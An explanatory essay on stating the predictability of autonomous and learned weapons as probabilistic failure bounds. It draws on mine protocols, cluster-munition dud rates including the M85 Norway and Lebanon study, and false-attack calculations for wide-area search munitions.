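# Stating the predictability of learned weapons as probabilities

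## What it means to state a weapon's predictability as a probability

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Some are old and crude. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists examples including landmines, close-in guns that shoot down missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target to dive into. The person who activates such a weapon does not choose the specific object it will strike, and usually cannot know when or where it will strike. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, in a group of governmental experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the ICRC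 (2026) wants them to prohibit the unpredictable ones. Such a prohibition requires a definition of predictability, and there are two quite different ways to define it.

The maker of a hypothetical loitering munition built to destroy air-defence radars could say that it fires only at radar signals matching entries in a specified list. The maker could instead say, with 95% confidence, that the munition attacks a wrong object in at most 1% of encounters in open desert by day.

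The first sentence specifies behaviour. Anyone who has the list can work out the response to a given signal before the weapon flies, and a lawyer who finds a civilian airport's radar on the list can have the maker remove that entry. The second sentence is a probabilistic bound. It gives an upper limit on how often one named failure occurs, and it needs all five of its parts to do so, but nobody can use it to work out the weapon's response to a particular object.

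The bound counts only wrongful engagements, meaning attacks on a person or thing that is not a lawful or intended target. It does not count radars that the munition flies past or bystanders who die beside a real radar, so a weapon could meet the bound and still be useless, or still kill many civilians. The 1% rate is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far lower. The rate applies to each harmless object the munition passes over, and a weapon with a 1% rate per flight would make far fewer wrongful engagements. A munition that passes over 200 harmless objects, with an independent 1% chance of attacking each, has an 87% chance of attacking at least one.

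The 95% is a confidence level, which describes the method that produced the bound. If the maker repeated the whole trial programme many times, with a fresh sample of objects each time, about 95 in 100 of the resulting bounds would be true. The score that recognition software attaches to a single picture is different. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose software labels something "94% pedestrian", and asks what that figure means for reliability and whether it should be 99.9%. On its own, the figure is very little evidence of reliability, because the software produces a score for any picture, whether or not anyone has checked how often such scores are right.

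The last part, "open desert by day", gives the operating conditions. These include the terrain, weather and light, and by implication the vehicles and people that turn up there and whatever the enemy does to hide. The maker has promised nothing outside these conditions. "99% accurate" hardly counts as a claim, because it gives a rate but none of the other four parts.

### Why learned recognition comes with a rate

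The first kind of sentence describes most existing autonomous weapons reasonably well. The ICRC describes an air-defence system as firing when an incoming object has a certain trajectory and a speed within a certain range. Engineers wrote that rule and can show it to others.

A learned version of the munition has a camera and, in place of the list, a neural network. This is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples, here thousands of pictures labelled "radar vehicle" or "something else". The developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes a rule, and the criterion is whatever the network picks up from the pictures. If the maker said "it fires only at things that look like radar vehicles", that would not specify what the network will classify as a radar vehicle.

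The maker could not practically list every response instead, because there are too many possible inputs. Even a small grey picture, 100 pixels by 100 in 256 shades, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. In a sense the network is already a full specification, because its file of numbers and the recipe for combining them determine the response to every possible picture. But a lawyer could not tell from the file what those responses are, and the practical way to find out is to run the network on pictures.

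So the maker tests on a sample and reports a rate. The ICRC reached the same conclusion in 2019, with some reluctance. It noted that testers cannot try every input, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have tried, and concluded that about such systems "one can speak only in terms of probability". The ethicist Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, had already made a stronger claim to the Geneva talks, that everything short of a law of physics has only a degree of predictability, which can in theory be represented as a probability. He still recommended a broad prohibition, partly because every software fix and new feature can change behaviour in ways that only another round of testing would reveal, and he thought no military could afford the testing. For the same reason, a bound strictly applies only to the version of the software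 that was tested.

### Where the probability comes from

A weapon described by a probability, such as the 1% in the imagined sentence, need not act at random or learn in use. Developers usually stop training a network before they deploy it, and a network frozen in this way can be fully deterministic, giving the same answer to the same picture every time. A few systems do go on learning in use, and *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), an analysis from GCSP, a Geneva security-policy institute, warns that generative and agentic AI can bring "uncontrolled non-determinism" into weapons.

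*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives a definition that makes the source of the probability plain. It concerns the chance that a classifier gets the next input wrong:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, such as a picture. I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability that x is the next input. Only Op involves chance, because the network either always gets a given input right or always gets it wrong. How often each input comes up depends on the world outside the network.

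Suppose the munition's network classifies every object correctly except lorries with a folded crane on the back, which it always mistakes for radar vehicles. In the desert where the maker ran the trials, one object in 200 is such a lorry, so the error rate is 0.5%, well within the bound. If an army then sends the munition to a container port where one object in ten is a crane lorry, the error rate rises to 10%, even though the network hasn't changed.

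This is distribution shift, a difference between the mix of situations on which a system was trained or tested and the mix it meets in use. The pictures at the port were familiar ones in new proportions, but pictures can also be entirely new. In an example from Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a camera trained in the glare of a desert missile range misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. Either way, the old rate no longer applies. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) states that random testing of any software supports probabilistic conclusions about the deployed system only on the assumption that the operational profile is accurate. Conformal prediction is one mathematical method for guaranteeing a learned system's error rate, but its standard guarantee also assumes that new cases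 resemble the old.

This worry predates current neural networks. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on the legal review of weapons, cites a 2008 task force of Pentagon advisers, which reported that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable on real data in the field. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) still lists misclassification under unfamiliar conditions among the main dangers of AI weapons. In war, the enemy may also change the mix deliberately. The ICRC points out that a user should expect constant attempts to fool the system. An enemy who learned that the weapon mistakes crane lorries for targets would want it to waste expensive munitions on them.

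The definition of λ also assumes that successive inputs are independent, but objects in a war zone often are not. Lorries travel in convoys, so twenty munitions released over a convoy of crane lorries could make the same mistake twenty times. Even if the rate is correct as a long-run average, months can pass without an error before many occur in a single afternoon.

### Reliability and predictability

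The convoy also shows why reliability and predictability need separate words. The ICRC uses "reliability" to mean how consistently a weapon functions as intended, which is in effect a measure of how often it fails. It uses "predictability" to mean knowledge of how the weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including its effects. In the narrow sense, predictability is knowing the process by which the system carries out its task, and in the broad sense it is knowing the outcome.

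Its example is a landmine, which may go off every time something above a certain weight presses on it. That makes the mine reliable and, in the narrow sense, predictable. In the broad sense it is unpredictable, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The ICRC says the same of anti-radar loitering weapons. Even if they attack only one type of signal and never miss, the user does not know which radar they will hit, where it will be, or who will be near it.

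The list looked like the more predictable of the imagined munition's two descriptions, and in the narrow sense it is. But it doesn't give the number of matching radars operating in the area tonight. The bound gives a little broad predictability, in the form of a total, and almost no narrow predictability. Neither description includes the information in the other, so a buyer might reasonably want both.

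The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a report on the problem in 2020, Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*. UNIDIR (2021) summarized the underlying demand as two requirements: AI should do what people expect of it, which is predictability, and should do it for intelligible reasons, which UNIDIR calls understandability. UNIDIR acknowledged in *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of the report, that there was still "significant ambiguity" about what either word means for an intelligent system. A probabilistic bound can partly meet the demand for predictability, but it doesn't make a system any more understandable.

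A weapon can be predictable without being reliable. A munition that attacks every crane lorry is consistently wrong. If the maker knows that the camera misses half of all radars in fog, a commander can hold the munitions back until the fog lifts. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do, and it counts both correct and incorrect outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) likewise notes that "failing could be predictable".

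For people near the weapon, knowing which faults to expect matters more than the average failure rate. Popular Science gives the example of a targeting camera that mistakes trees for civilians. If testing has revealed this fault, soldiers know to watch for it. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and this never came up in testing, they have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over. Both faults might occur at the same rate. Holland Michel, whose second report for UNIDIR is about errors like the radiator one, calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". A bound can be true of such failures because it limits how many there will be without anyone having to know what they are, which is both its attraction and its weakness.

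It also follows that "how reliable is it?" is a poor question to ask about a weapon. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to critics of autonomous weapons who treat reliability as a simple measure. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to a seller who quotes a single high percentage.

### What the law asks for

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan or launch attacks. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians,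 including calling off the attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to conduct an Article 36 review, which determines whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

A bound on wrongful engagements bears mostly on distinction. It doesn't cover harm to a family living beside a real radar, which is a question of proportionality. Even for distinction, the bound fits the legal requirement awkwardly. The ICRC holds that a commander must ensure, at the moment of activation, that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, over the whole area and the whole time that the weapon is active. Read literally, this requirement would allow no rate of wrongful engagements above zero. Yet in the same paper the ICRC tells users to consider the risk of error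 and malfunction, and asks that they be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate, which a stated probability could help them judge.

The ICRC is most sceptical about swarms, groups of machines whose interactions can produce behaviour that no single machine shows. It writes that their predictability would have to rest on "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs", and it doubts that a commander could then foresee the effects well enough to direct or limit them. It thinks swarms that depend on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful everywhere.

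The objection is much stronger when it is about where the distribution comes from than when it is about probability as such. An objection to probability itself would also apply to howitzers, which are lawful even though gunners describe the spread of their shells statistically. A shell's spread depends on the charge, the barrel and the wind, which gunners can measure at the front as well as on the range, whereas a recogniser's error rate depends on what is driving past, which the commander does not control and the enemy can change. The ICRC's proposed strict limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack also help with this problem, because a smaller area and a shorter flight make it easier to check that what the weapon will encounter resembles what was in the test.

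## Mines and cluster munitions: failure rates written into law and policy

Weapons law already sets limits on failure rates for weapons that do not learn. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW, the convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, adopted an amended Protocol II on mines. Its Technical Annex, reprinted in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, sets limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or guns scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that leaves it inert, typically a battery that runs flat. With both mechanisms, no more than one in a thousand activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days.

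If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, 1,000 mines remain after a month. At most ten may still work on day 120, so the back-up has to disable at least 99% of those 1,000.

The same annex also contains a specification, which requires an anti-personnel mine to return a signal to a mine detector equivalent to that of at least 8 grams of iron in a single lump. An inspector can check this with one mine and one detector. It was natural to write the failure limit as a rate, because inspecting a single mine can't show whether its type fails 10% of the time, and the maker doesn't know which individual mines will fail.

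The mine limits have three of the five parts of a complete bound: a named failure, a rate, and the population the rate applies to, which is activated mines. They lack a confidence level and operating conditions. Without a confidence level, a government could test 20 mines, see two fail and declare that it had met the 10% limit, although a type with a true failure rate of 25% would have two or fewer failures about one time in eleven. The annex does not mention frost, mud or sand, and it is unclear whether the 10% limit has to hold in all of them or only in the conditions of the maker's trials. Mines must be "designed and constructed so that" the limits hold, so the duty applies to their design. If 15% of the mines in a valley were still intact at the end of the month, that would be evidence of a breach, but the army could attribute the failures to local conditions.

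It is easy to mistake which mines the limit applies to. Five days after the conference ended, a British defence minister, Earl Howe, told the House of Lords that 99.9% of the mines that fail to self-destruct must be inactive within 120 days (Hansard, 1996). The treaty allows one in a thousand of all activated mines to still work after that time. Howe's version, probably a slip, is ten times stricter, and in the example above it would allow one working mine instead of ten. He added that any such mines Britain bought in future would meet the requirement.

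The protocol prohibits the use of scattered anti-personnel mines that do not meet the limits, though states could defer part of the obligation for up to nine years for mines they already had. Mines laid by hand must meet the same limits unless the army fences and marks the minefield, monitors it to keep civilians out, and clears it before leaving. Mines in such a field need no self-destruct mechanism. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no percentage and requires only an "effective" mechanism to the extent feasible.

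### The American 1%

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small submunitions over an area. Some fail to explode, and these duds can kill people for decades. The US Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2023) reports that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine-clearance specialists have frequently reported rates of 10% to 30%.

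In June 2008 the US Department of Defense decided that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded on the battlefield, and that no commander could waive the rule. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017), this meant the military would have to withdraw all but a tiny fraction of its stockpile by the end of 2018. The policy also affected purchases. The Congressional briefing records that in December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead because up to 5% of its submunitions were duds.

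Congress put the same number into an export law signed in December 2009 and repeated in later years. The law bars the transfer of cluster munitions unless their submunitions, "after arming", leave no more than 1% unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". This bound is better than the mine protocol's because it covers operating conditions, and meeting the limit only on the easiest ground would not be enough.

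The deadline never took effect. On November 30, 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed a memo that let commanders use cluster munitions with failure rates above 1% in extreme situations and set no new date for replacing them. He cited a more dangerous world and several years of underfunding for replacements. The 1% limit still applied to purchases of new munitions, but a munition could qualify instead by having "advanced features" that reduce the risk from duds.

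In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send Ukraine cluster shells for 155 mm guns. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, told reporters that five comprehensive tests between 1998 and 2020 had demonstrated a dud rate below 2.35%. An American official quoted in European Pravda's *US explains why its cluster munitions pose less of a threat to civilians* (2023) added that the military had tested the shells, models M864 and M483A1, by live fire, not in simulation. The 2.35% figure was more than twice what the export law allowed, so the administration used a power to give Ukraine up to $122 million in aid regardless of certain other laws.

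The figure is given to two decimal places, but without a confidence level or any description of the ground, the guns or the age of the shells in the tests. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2023) criticizes the US for not explaining how it reached the number. Oman Observer's *Cluster weapons U.S. is Sending Ukraine often fail to detonate* calculates that this rate means about three unexploded grenades for every two shells, and reports that observers have seen rates seven times higher in combat. Norwegian People's Aid is a charity that clears unexploded weapons and campaigns against cluster munitions. Based on its clearance work in Iraq and Lebanon, *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* estimates that at least 20% is more realistic for the M42 and M46 bomblets inside the M864.

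### The M85 on the range and in Lebanon

A clearance organisation's estimate from experience isn't a measurement, but *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) gives careful figures for one bomblet from both a test range and a war. It was written by a British bomb-disposal expert, the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment and an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, with money from the Norwegian foreign ministry.

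Israel Military Industries had developed the M85 to solve the dud problem of the American M42, M46 and M77 bomblets. It weighs 292 grams, and the version the study examined was packed 49 to a shell. If it fails to explode on impact, a burning delay should set it off a few seconds later. Governments regarded it as the best available, and many that owned it claimed a failure rate under 1%. When British gunners fired more than 100,000 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a rate of 0.74%. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%, but nobody had kept systematic records.

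Norway also owned the bomblet, and in 2004 its government told a CCW meeting that it accepted no more than 1% duds whatever the climate and terrain. Tests in 2005 gave dud rates of 2.04% for the Norwegian stock and 2.3% for the British, and Norway's defence minister ordered a larger trial. In the autumn of 2006 the army fired 192 shells onto a flat field of sand and gravel at Hjerkinn, where acoustic and optical sensors logged every explosion. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 were duds, or 1.11%. To show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence, a sample of 10,000 can contain no more than 83 duds.

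Israel had by then used the M85 in southern Lebanon, during its 34-day war with Hezbollah that summer. The Israeli military released no data on how many shells it had fired or where, so King and colleagues estimated the numbers from evidence at the strike sites. They identified 107 places where clearance teams had reported either the M85 or a near-identical bomblet without the self-destruct delay, and confirmed 19 of them as M85 sites. They analysed six in detail, and a specially trained team cleared four of those on the surface and to a depth of 20 cm. At each site the researchers counted the duds and estimated how many shells had opened overhead from the debris each shell leaves: the empty casing and its crater, the detached base, and the plate that pushes the bomblets out. Each shell carried 49 bomblets, so they multiplied the number of shells by 49 to get the total.

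At three sites the evidence was good enough for a firm rate.

| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2006, smaller propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norway, 2006, larger propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, site 804 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

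At the other three sites they could not determine the number of shells, so they worked backwards from the duds. One site had at least 20 duds in an area 50 metres by 50 metres. At a 1% failure rate, leaving that many would have taken about 40 shells fired at the same small target, and there was no sign of such a bombardment on the ground.

The main weakness is how the sites were chosen. Clearance teams reported a place only if they found duds there, so any strike that left none is missing, as King and colleagues acknowledge. This could matter a great deal, because at a true rate of 1% about six shells in ten would leave no duds. But it can't plausibly reconcile the findings with a 1% rate, because if bomblets fail independently, a shell with that rate leaves six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings. An average of 5% or 6% across all of southern Lebanon would be much harder to rule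 out, and another clearance group put one further site at 1.5% to 3% after a quick visit, while recommending a fuller search. The study claims that the rate was often far higher than in tests, without estimating a national average, and the three sites are good evidence for that claim.

The study also excluded shells that had malfunctioned as a whole, by hitting the ground unopened or opening too low. At site 601 Alpha, three of the four shells had malfunctioned this way, leaving 43 duds. Counting them would have raised the site's failure rate from 12.2% to 25%. The exclusion is sensible for judging the bomblet, but a farmer working that land has to avoid all 49 duds.

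### Why the range was wrong

An M85 bomblet must arm before it can explode. The spin of the shell flings the bomblets outwards, and a ribbon unfurls from each one. Drag on the ribbon unscrews a striker, and the spin then moves a slide across until the detonator sits beneath the striker. King and colleagues count at least 20 ways this can go wrong. The self-destruct delay adds less protection than its name suggests, because it can work only if the bomblet has armed and it uses the same detonator as the impact fuze.

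Spin explains part of the difference. The bomblets are stacked, each with its fuze inside the base of the next, and as they separate, one can lever against another and crimp the slot that the slide moves through. A bigger propellant charge makes the shell fly faster and spin more, and in Norway it raised the failure rate from 0.92% to 1.47%. The Norwegian guns could take at most five charge modules, while Israel, Britain and Germany have longer-barrelled guns that take six. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows which charges its crews used, but they may well have fired at higher spin rates than the Norwegian trial reached.

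The ground at Hjerkinn was hard gravel, which is ideal for an impact fuze, so only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets depended on the self-destruct delay, which failed in nine of them. The trials therefore barely tested the feature that had made the M85 the model for a treaty exemption. Many more bomblets would have depended on it in soft soil or thick vegetation. Yet most of the ground in Lebanon was also hard and stony, although olive trees caught some bomblets. The weather was good, and the gunners were professionals under little pressure. The study describes Lebanon as a favourable place for the M85 overall, and predicts worse results from old stocks and badly trained crews.

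Neither factor looks big enough to raise the failure rate from 1% to 10%. About one dud in ten had armed in Norway, compared with about half in Lebanon. The rate of unarmed duds was therefore roughly five times higher in Lebanon (5% against 1%), and the rate of armed duds roughly fifty times higher (5% against 0.1%). Crimping cannot explain the armed duds, because a crimped bomblet never arms. For bomblets that had armed and landed properly, King and colleagues suspect a faulty explosive component, and a bad detonator would make both fuzes fail. The Lebanese bomblets dated from 1990 and were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, but King and colleagues doubt that the age difference mattered much, which leaves a good part of the gap unexplained.

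The M85 shows that distribution shift can also affect a weapon with no learned components. Its mechanism is fully specified, but range tests still gave the wrong failure rate because the rate depended on the mix of spins, surfaces and crews, which was different in Lebanon. Ageing differs slightly from distribution shift because it changes the weapon itself, whereas a frozen neural network does not degrade with age. Otherwise, the M85's owners were in much the same position as someone buying a learned recogniser on the basis of a test score, though they had the advantage of being able to take a dud apart and see what had broken.

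More realistic tests would help only up to a point. Leon Springer, a US Army fuze specialist, told an expert meeting in 2007 that tests could not economically cover all conditions of use and that no test can substitute for actual ageing. Testers would also have to search for live duds after trials in deep snow or dense woodland.

### What counts as a failure

Some of the lowest published dud rates for the M85 count only duds that have armed. Its manufacturer advertised a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% on this basis. Counted the same way, the 104 Norwegian duds fall to nine, and the rate falls from 1.11% to about 0.1%. In Lebanon the equivalent rate was around 5%, some 83 times the advertised one.

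Unarmed bomblets can still explode, though the argument for counting this way is that they are safe. Norwegian researchers put 133 unarmed duds of two types, the M85 and a German bomblet, into cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected nothing to happen, but 32 exploded, and each destroyed its mixer.

Germany proposed a limit of 1% on "dangerous" duds in the CCW in May 2007. King and colleagues calculated that a bomblet could meet this limit with a total failure rate of 10% or more. The words "after arming" in the American export law appear to allow a similar difference between the limited rate and the total failure rate. A reviewer who sees a percentage for a learned weapon should check which failures it excludes. For example, the definition of "wrongful engagement" might leave out cases where the operator had entered the wrong area or the target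 data was old.

### Design features instead of a percentage

While the CCW talks dragged on, Norway led the separate Oslo process to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians. The United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed away. Nearly all the participants were willing to ban older bomblets, but they disagreed about newer ones. Britain circulated a draft that would ban only submunitions without a fail-safe mechanism, which would have kept the M85 legal. Other governments wanted a maximum failure rate, such as 1%. Austria and Norway had suspended use of their M85s and opposed any exemption for self-destruct bomblets.

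The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the negotiators agreed in Dublin in May 2008, contains no failure rate. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition only if it has all of five features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

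The M85 has none of them. The clause and the American standard also permit different weapons. The US Air Force's CBU-97 met the 1% policy, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it fails the Convention's first condition because it releases ten canisters with four warheads each.

The clause gives its purpose as avoiding "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". A low failure rate could only help with the second, because a perfectly reliable cluster shell still scatters explosions over everyone in the area. King and colleagues argued to the negotiators mainly that a limit would be hard to verify. Each government and manufacturer would choose its own test conditions, few publish their data, and a treaty limit would need common test standards and inspections that few states would accept. They also warned that a percentage could make the weapons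 respectable and so increase their use, citing a finding from Basra that the promise of a low failure rate had made British forces less careful with the M85.

Even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, where the UN-backed clearance centre estimated that Israel had fired about four million submunitions of all types. A limit on the number of submunitions in each munition does not require estimating a probability of failure. A munition with nine submunitions can leave at most nine duds. Anyone can check the number by opening a munition, although the limit does not restrict how many munitions an army fires.

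Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* calls the M85 study pivotal in the negotiations. The charity helped write the study, so its judgement is not neutral, but the negotiations did produce the result the study had argued for.

The governments on the other side had a reasonable case for a percentage limit. It addresses the harm from duds directly, while rules about weight and number do so only indirectly and give manufacturers no reason to improve a small bomblet. Improvement was possible, since the M85 failed much less often in Lebanon than the American bomblets, though the study could not establish how much of that was due to the self-destruct delay. American officials preferred what they called "technological fixes", and argued that armies without cluster munitions would fire more massed artillery and rockets and cause more destruction. The Congressional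 Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022) notes that China, Russia and South Korea said they could not afford to replace all their submunitions with smart ones.

The M85 evidence favours the Convention's approach on whether a 1% limit would have worked as law. The M85, the best bomblet on the market, had a failure rate of about 1% on the test range and about 10% at the sites measured in Lebanon. A lawyer with only the test report could not have known about the higher rate. The argument continues. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release*, published with the re-released M85 study, rejects claims that anyone can build a submunition with a 1% failure rate in combat.

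### Duds and wrong targets

Only some of this carries over to learned weapons, because a dud is a physical fault. Whether a bomblet explodes depends on its parts, its spin and what it lands on, not on whether the person nearby is a soldier or a civilian, so the Norwegian army could measure the dud rate on an empty field. A test on an empty field would reveal almost nothing about wrongful engagements, because there would be nothing there to engage wrongly. The testers would have to fill the range with buses, tractors and ambulances, in roughly the proportions found in a future war.

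An enemy can do a lot to make a recogniser fail but little to make bomblets fail. Wrongful engagements are also harder to count than duds. A dud lies in the ground until somebody finds it, and nobody disputes what it is. To count a wrongful engagement, investigators have to establish what the weapon hit and whether it was a lawful target, sometimes from a burnt wreck.

The Convention's exemption requires each submunition to detect and engage a single target object, which in effect means a weapon that finds its own target, but it sets no limit on how often the weapon may pick the wrong one. Such a limit would also be hard to check. King and colleagues thought it would be prohibitively expensive to run live-fire tests of these sensor-fuzed munitions on a scale large enough to be statistically meaningful.

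## Search munitions and Patriot: from error per object to wrong attacks per mission

Researchers can study wrong targets through calculation as well as live-fire trials. Around 2000, analysts working for the US Air Force calculated how often a munition that finds its own targets would attack the wrong object. The Air Force was developing wide-area search munitions such as the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). These were small expendable aircraft meant to fly over an area, look for military vehicles, and dive into the first one they recognised.

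Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, describes a search munition by its false-attack rate, the expected number of wrong attacks per unit of area searched. He is mainly concerned with wasted munitions, since one that hits a bus can't go on to destroy a missile launcher. Earlier analyses had found this rate to be the most important single factor in whether search munitions succeeded. He also points out that the same method can estimate the expected harm to civilian vehicles.

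### From one object to fifty square kilometres

The false-attack rate, a, is the density of confusable objects multiplied by the chance that the munition attacks one it encounters. Confusable objects are those close enough to a real target in size or shape to fool the recognition software. With two civilian lorries per square kilometre and a 1% chance of attacking each, a is 0.02 false attacks per square kilometre.

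To get from there to a whole mission, divide the search area A into a large number n of equal patches, so small that none is likely to hold more than one confusable object. The chance of a wrongful engagement in any one patch is aA/n. If the patches are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a wrongful engagement is (1 − aA/n)^n. As the patches shrink, this approaches exp(−aA), which gives:

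chance of at least one wrongful engagement = 1 − exp(−aA)

Suppose a munition with a 1% error rate per object searches 50 square kilometres, the area Jacques uses in one of his own examples.

| Civilian vehicles per square kilometre | Vehicles in the search area | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 500 | 5 | 99% |

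The software is identical in all three rows, and its maker could truthfully advertise a 1% error rate in each. To make the munition as safe among two vehicles per square kilometre as it is among 0.1, the maker would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. The weapon's effects therefore depend on where the army sends it and how much ground it covers, as well as on its error rate per object.

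Jacques, for example, expects a munition hunting a Scud missile launcher in the desert to have a much lower false-attack rate than one looking for a command van near a highway intersection. The missions differ in target as well as place, and a van resembles far more civilian vehicles than a Scud launcher does. He thinks analysts can usually estimate the error per object from flight tests in which an aircraft carries the sensor, but they have to vary the density of objects to suit the terrain.

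Density also varies within a single search area. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, allow for this by adding up the risk along the flight path instead of multiplying one average density by the whole area. If a search area consists of 49 square kilometres of near-empty country with 0.1 vehicles per square kilometre and one square kilometre of town with 95 vehicles, the total is again about 100 vehicles, and the chance of a wrongful engagement is again 63%. If the commander excludes the town, the chance falls to about 5%.

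### What the formula leaves out

The 63% figure applies when the munition searches the whole area without attacking a real target. If the area contains a real target, the munition may find it first and destroy itself in the attack. Kish and colleagues derive a formula for this case. With one real target somewhere in the area and an 80% chance of recognising it, the munition in the middle row has a 51% chance of attacking the target and a 42% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. In the remaining 7% of missions it attacks nothing.

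A drone that carries several missiles can keep attacking after a mistake, and in the middle row it would have a 26% chance of making two or more wrongful engagements. Scharre (2016) compares two anti-radar weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The HARM, a fast missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the operator knows or suspects. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same recognition fault, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target to attack because it covers more ground.

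The error rate per object also depends on what counts as an object. Suppose a munition attacks 1% of the civilian lorries it passes and never attacks sheds. If the test range has nine sheds for every lorry, the maker can report an error rate of 0.1% per object. Counting the sheds doesn't change the number of wrongful engagements per square kilometre, so a rate per area is harder to lower in this way. Engineers still score learned recognisers by area. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024), which concerns software that looks for unexploded ordnance on a runway, divides the number of false detections by the area of runway in the video. But that figure holds only for similar runways and would be a poor guide to the rate in a scrapyard.

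The error per object also depends on the threshold at which recognition software declares something a target. With a lower threshold, the software recognises more real targets but also mistakes more false targets for real ones. On the illustrative curve that Kish and colleagues use, software set to recognise 56% of real targets wrongly attacks about 1.3% of the false targets it encounters, and software set to recognise 72% wrongly attacks about 2.5%. A reviewer who receives an error rate needs to know which threshold produced it and whether soldiers can change that threshold.

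Kish and colleagues propose that the designer or mission planner set a maximum chance of a false attack for the whole flight, and choose the threshold to meet it. They call a low chance of false attacks "crucial for making autonomous operation acceptable to the war fighter". Such a limit is much more useful than an error rate per object, because it already accounts for the area searched and the traffic in it. Its weakness is the traffic figure, because the paper takes the density of false targets from the enemy's order of battle, a list of military units. That list might give the number of decoys, but it won't include civilian lorries.

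### Errors that come together

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Jacques shows with a small example why they usually aren't, even when two munitions never communicate. Three kinds of harmless object are present, and the software mistakes them for targets at different rates:

| Kind of object | Share of all harmless objects | Chance of a false report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
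| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% |

The error rate averaged over all objects is 10%. If one munition falsely reports an object and a second munition then comes across it, the false report raises the probability that the object is of the error-prone third kind from 30% to 60%. The second munition then has a 14.5% chance of making the same mistake. If the first munition had correctly ignored the object, that chance would be 9.5%.

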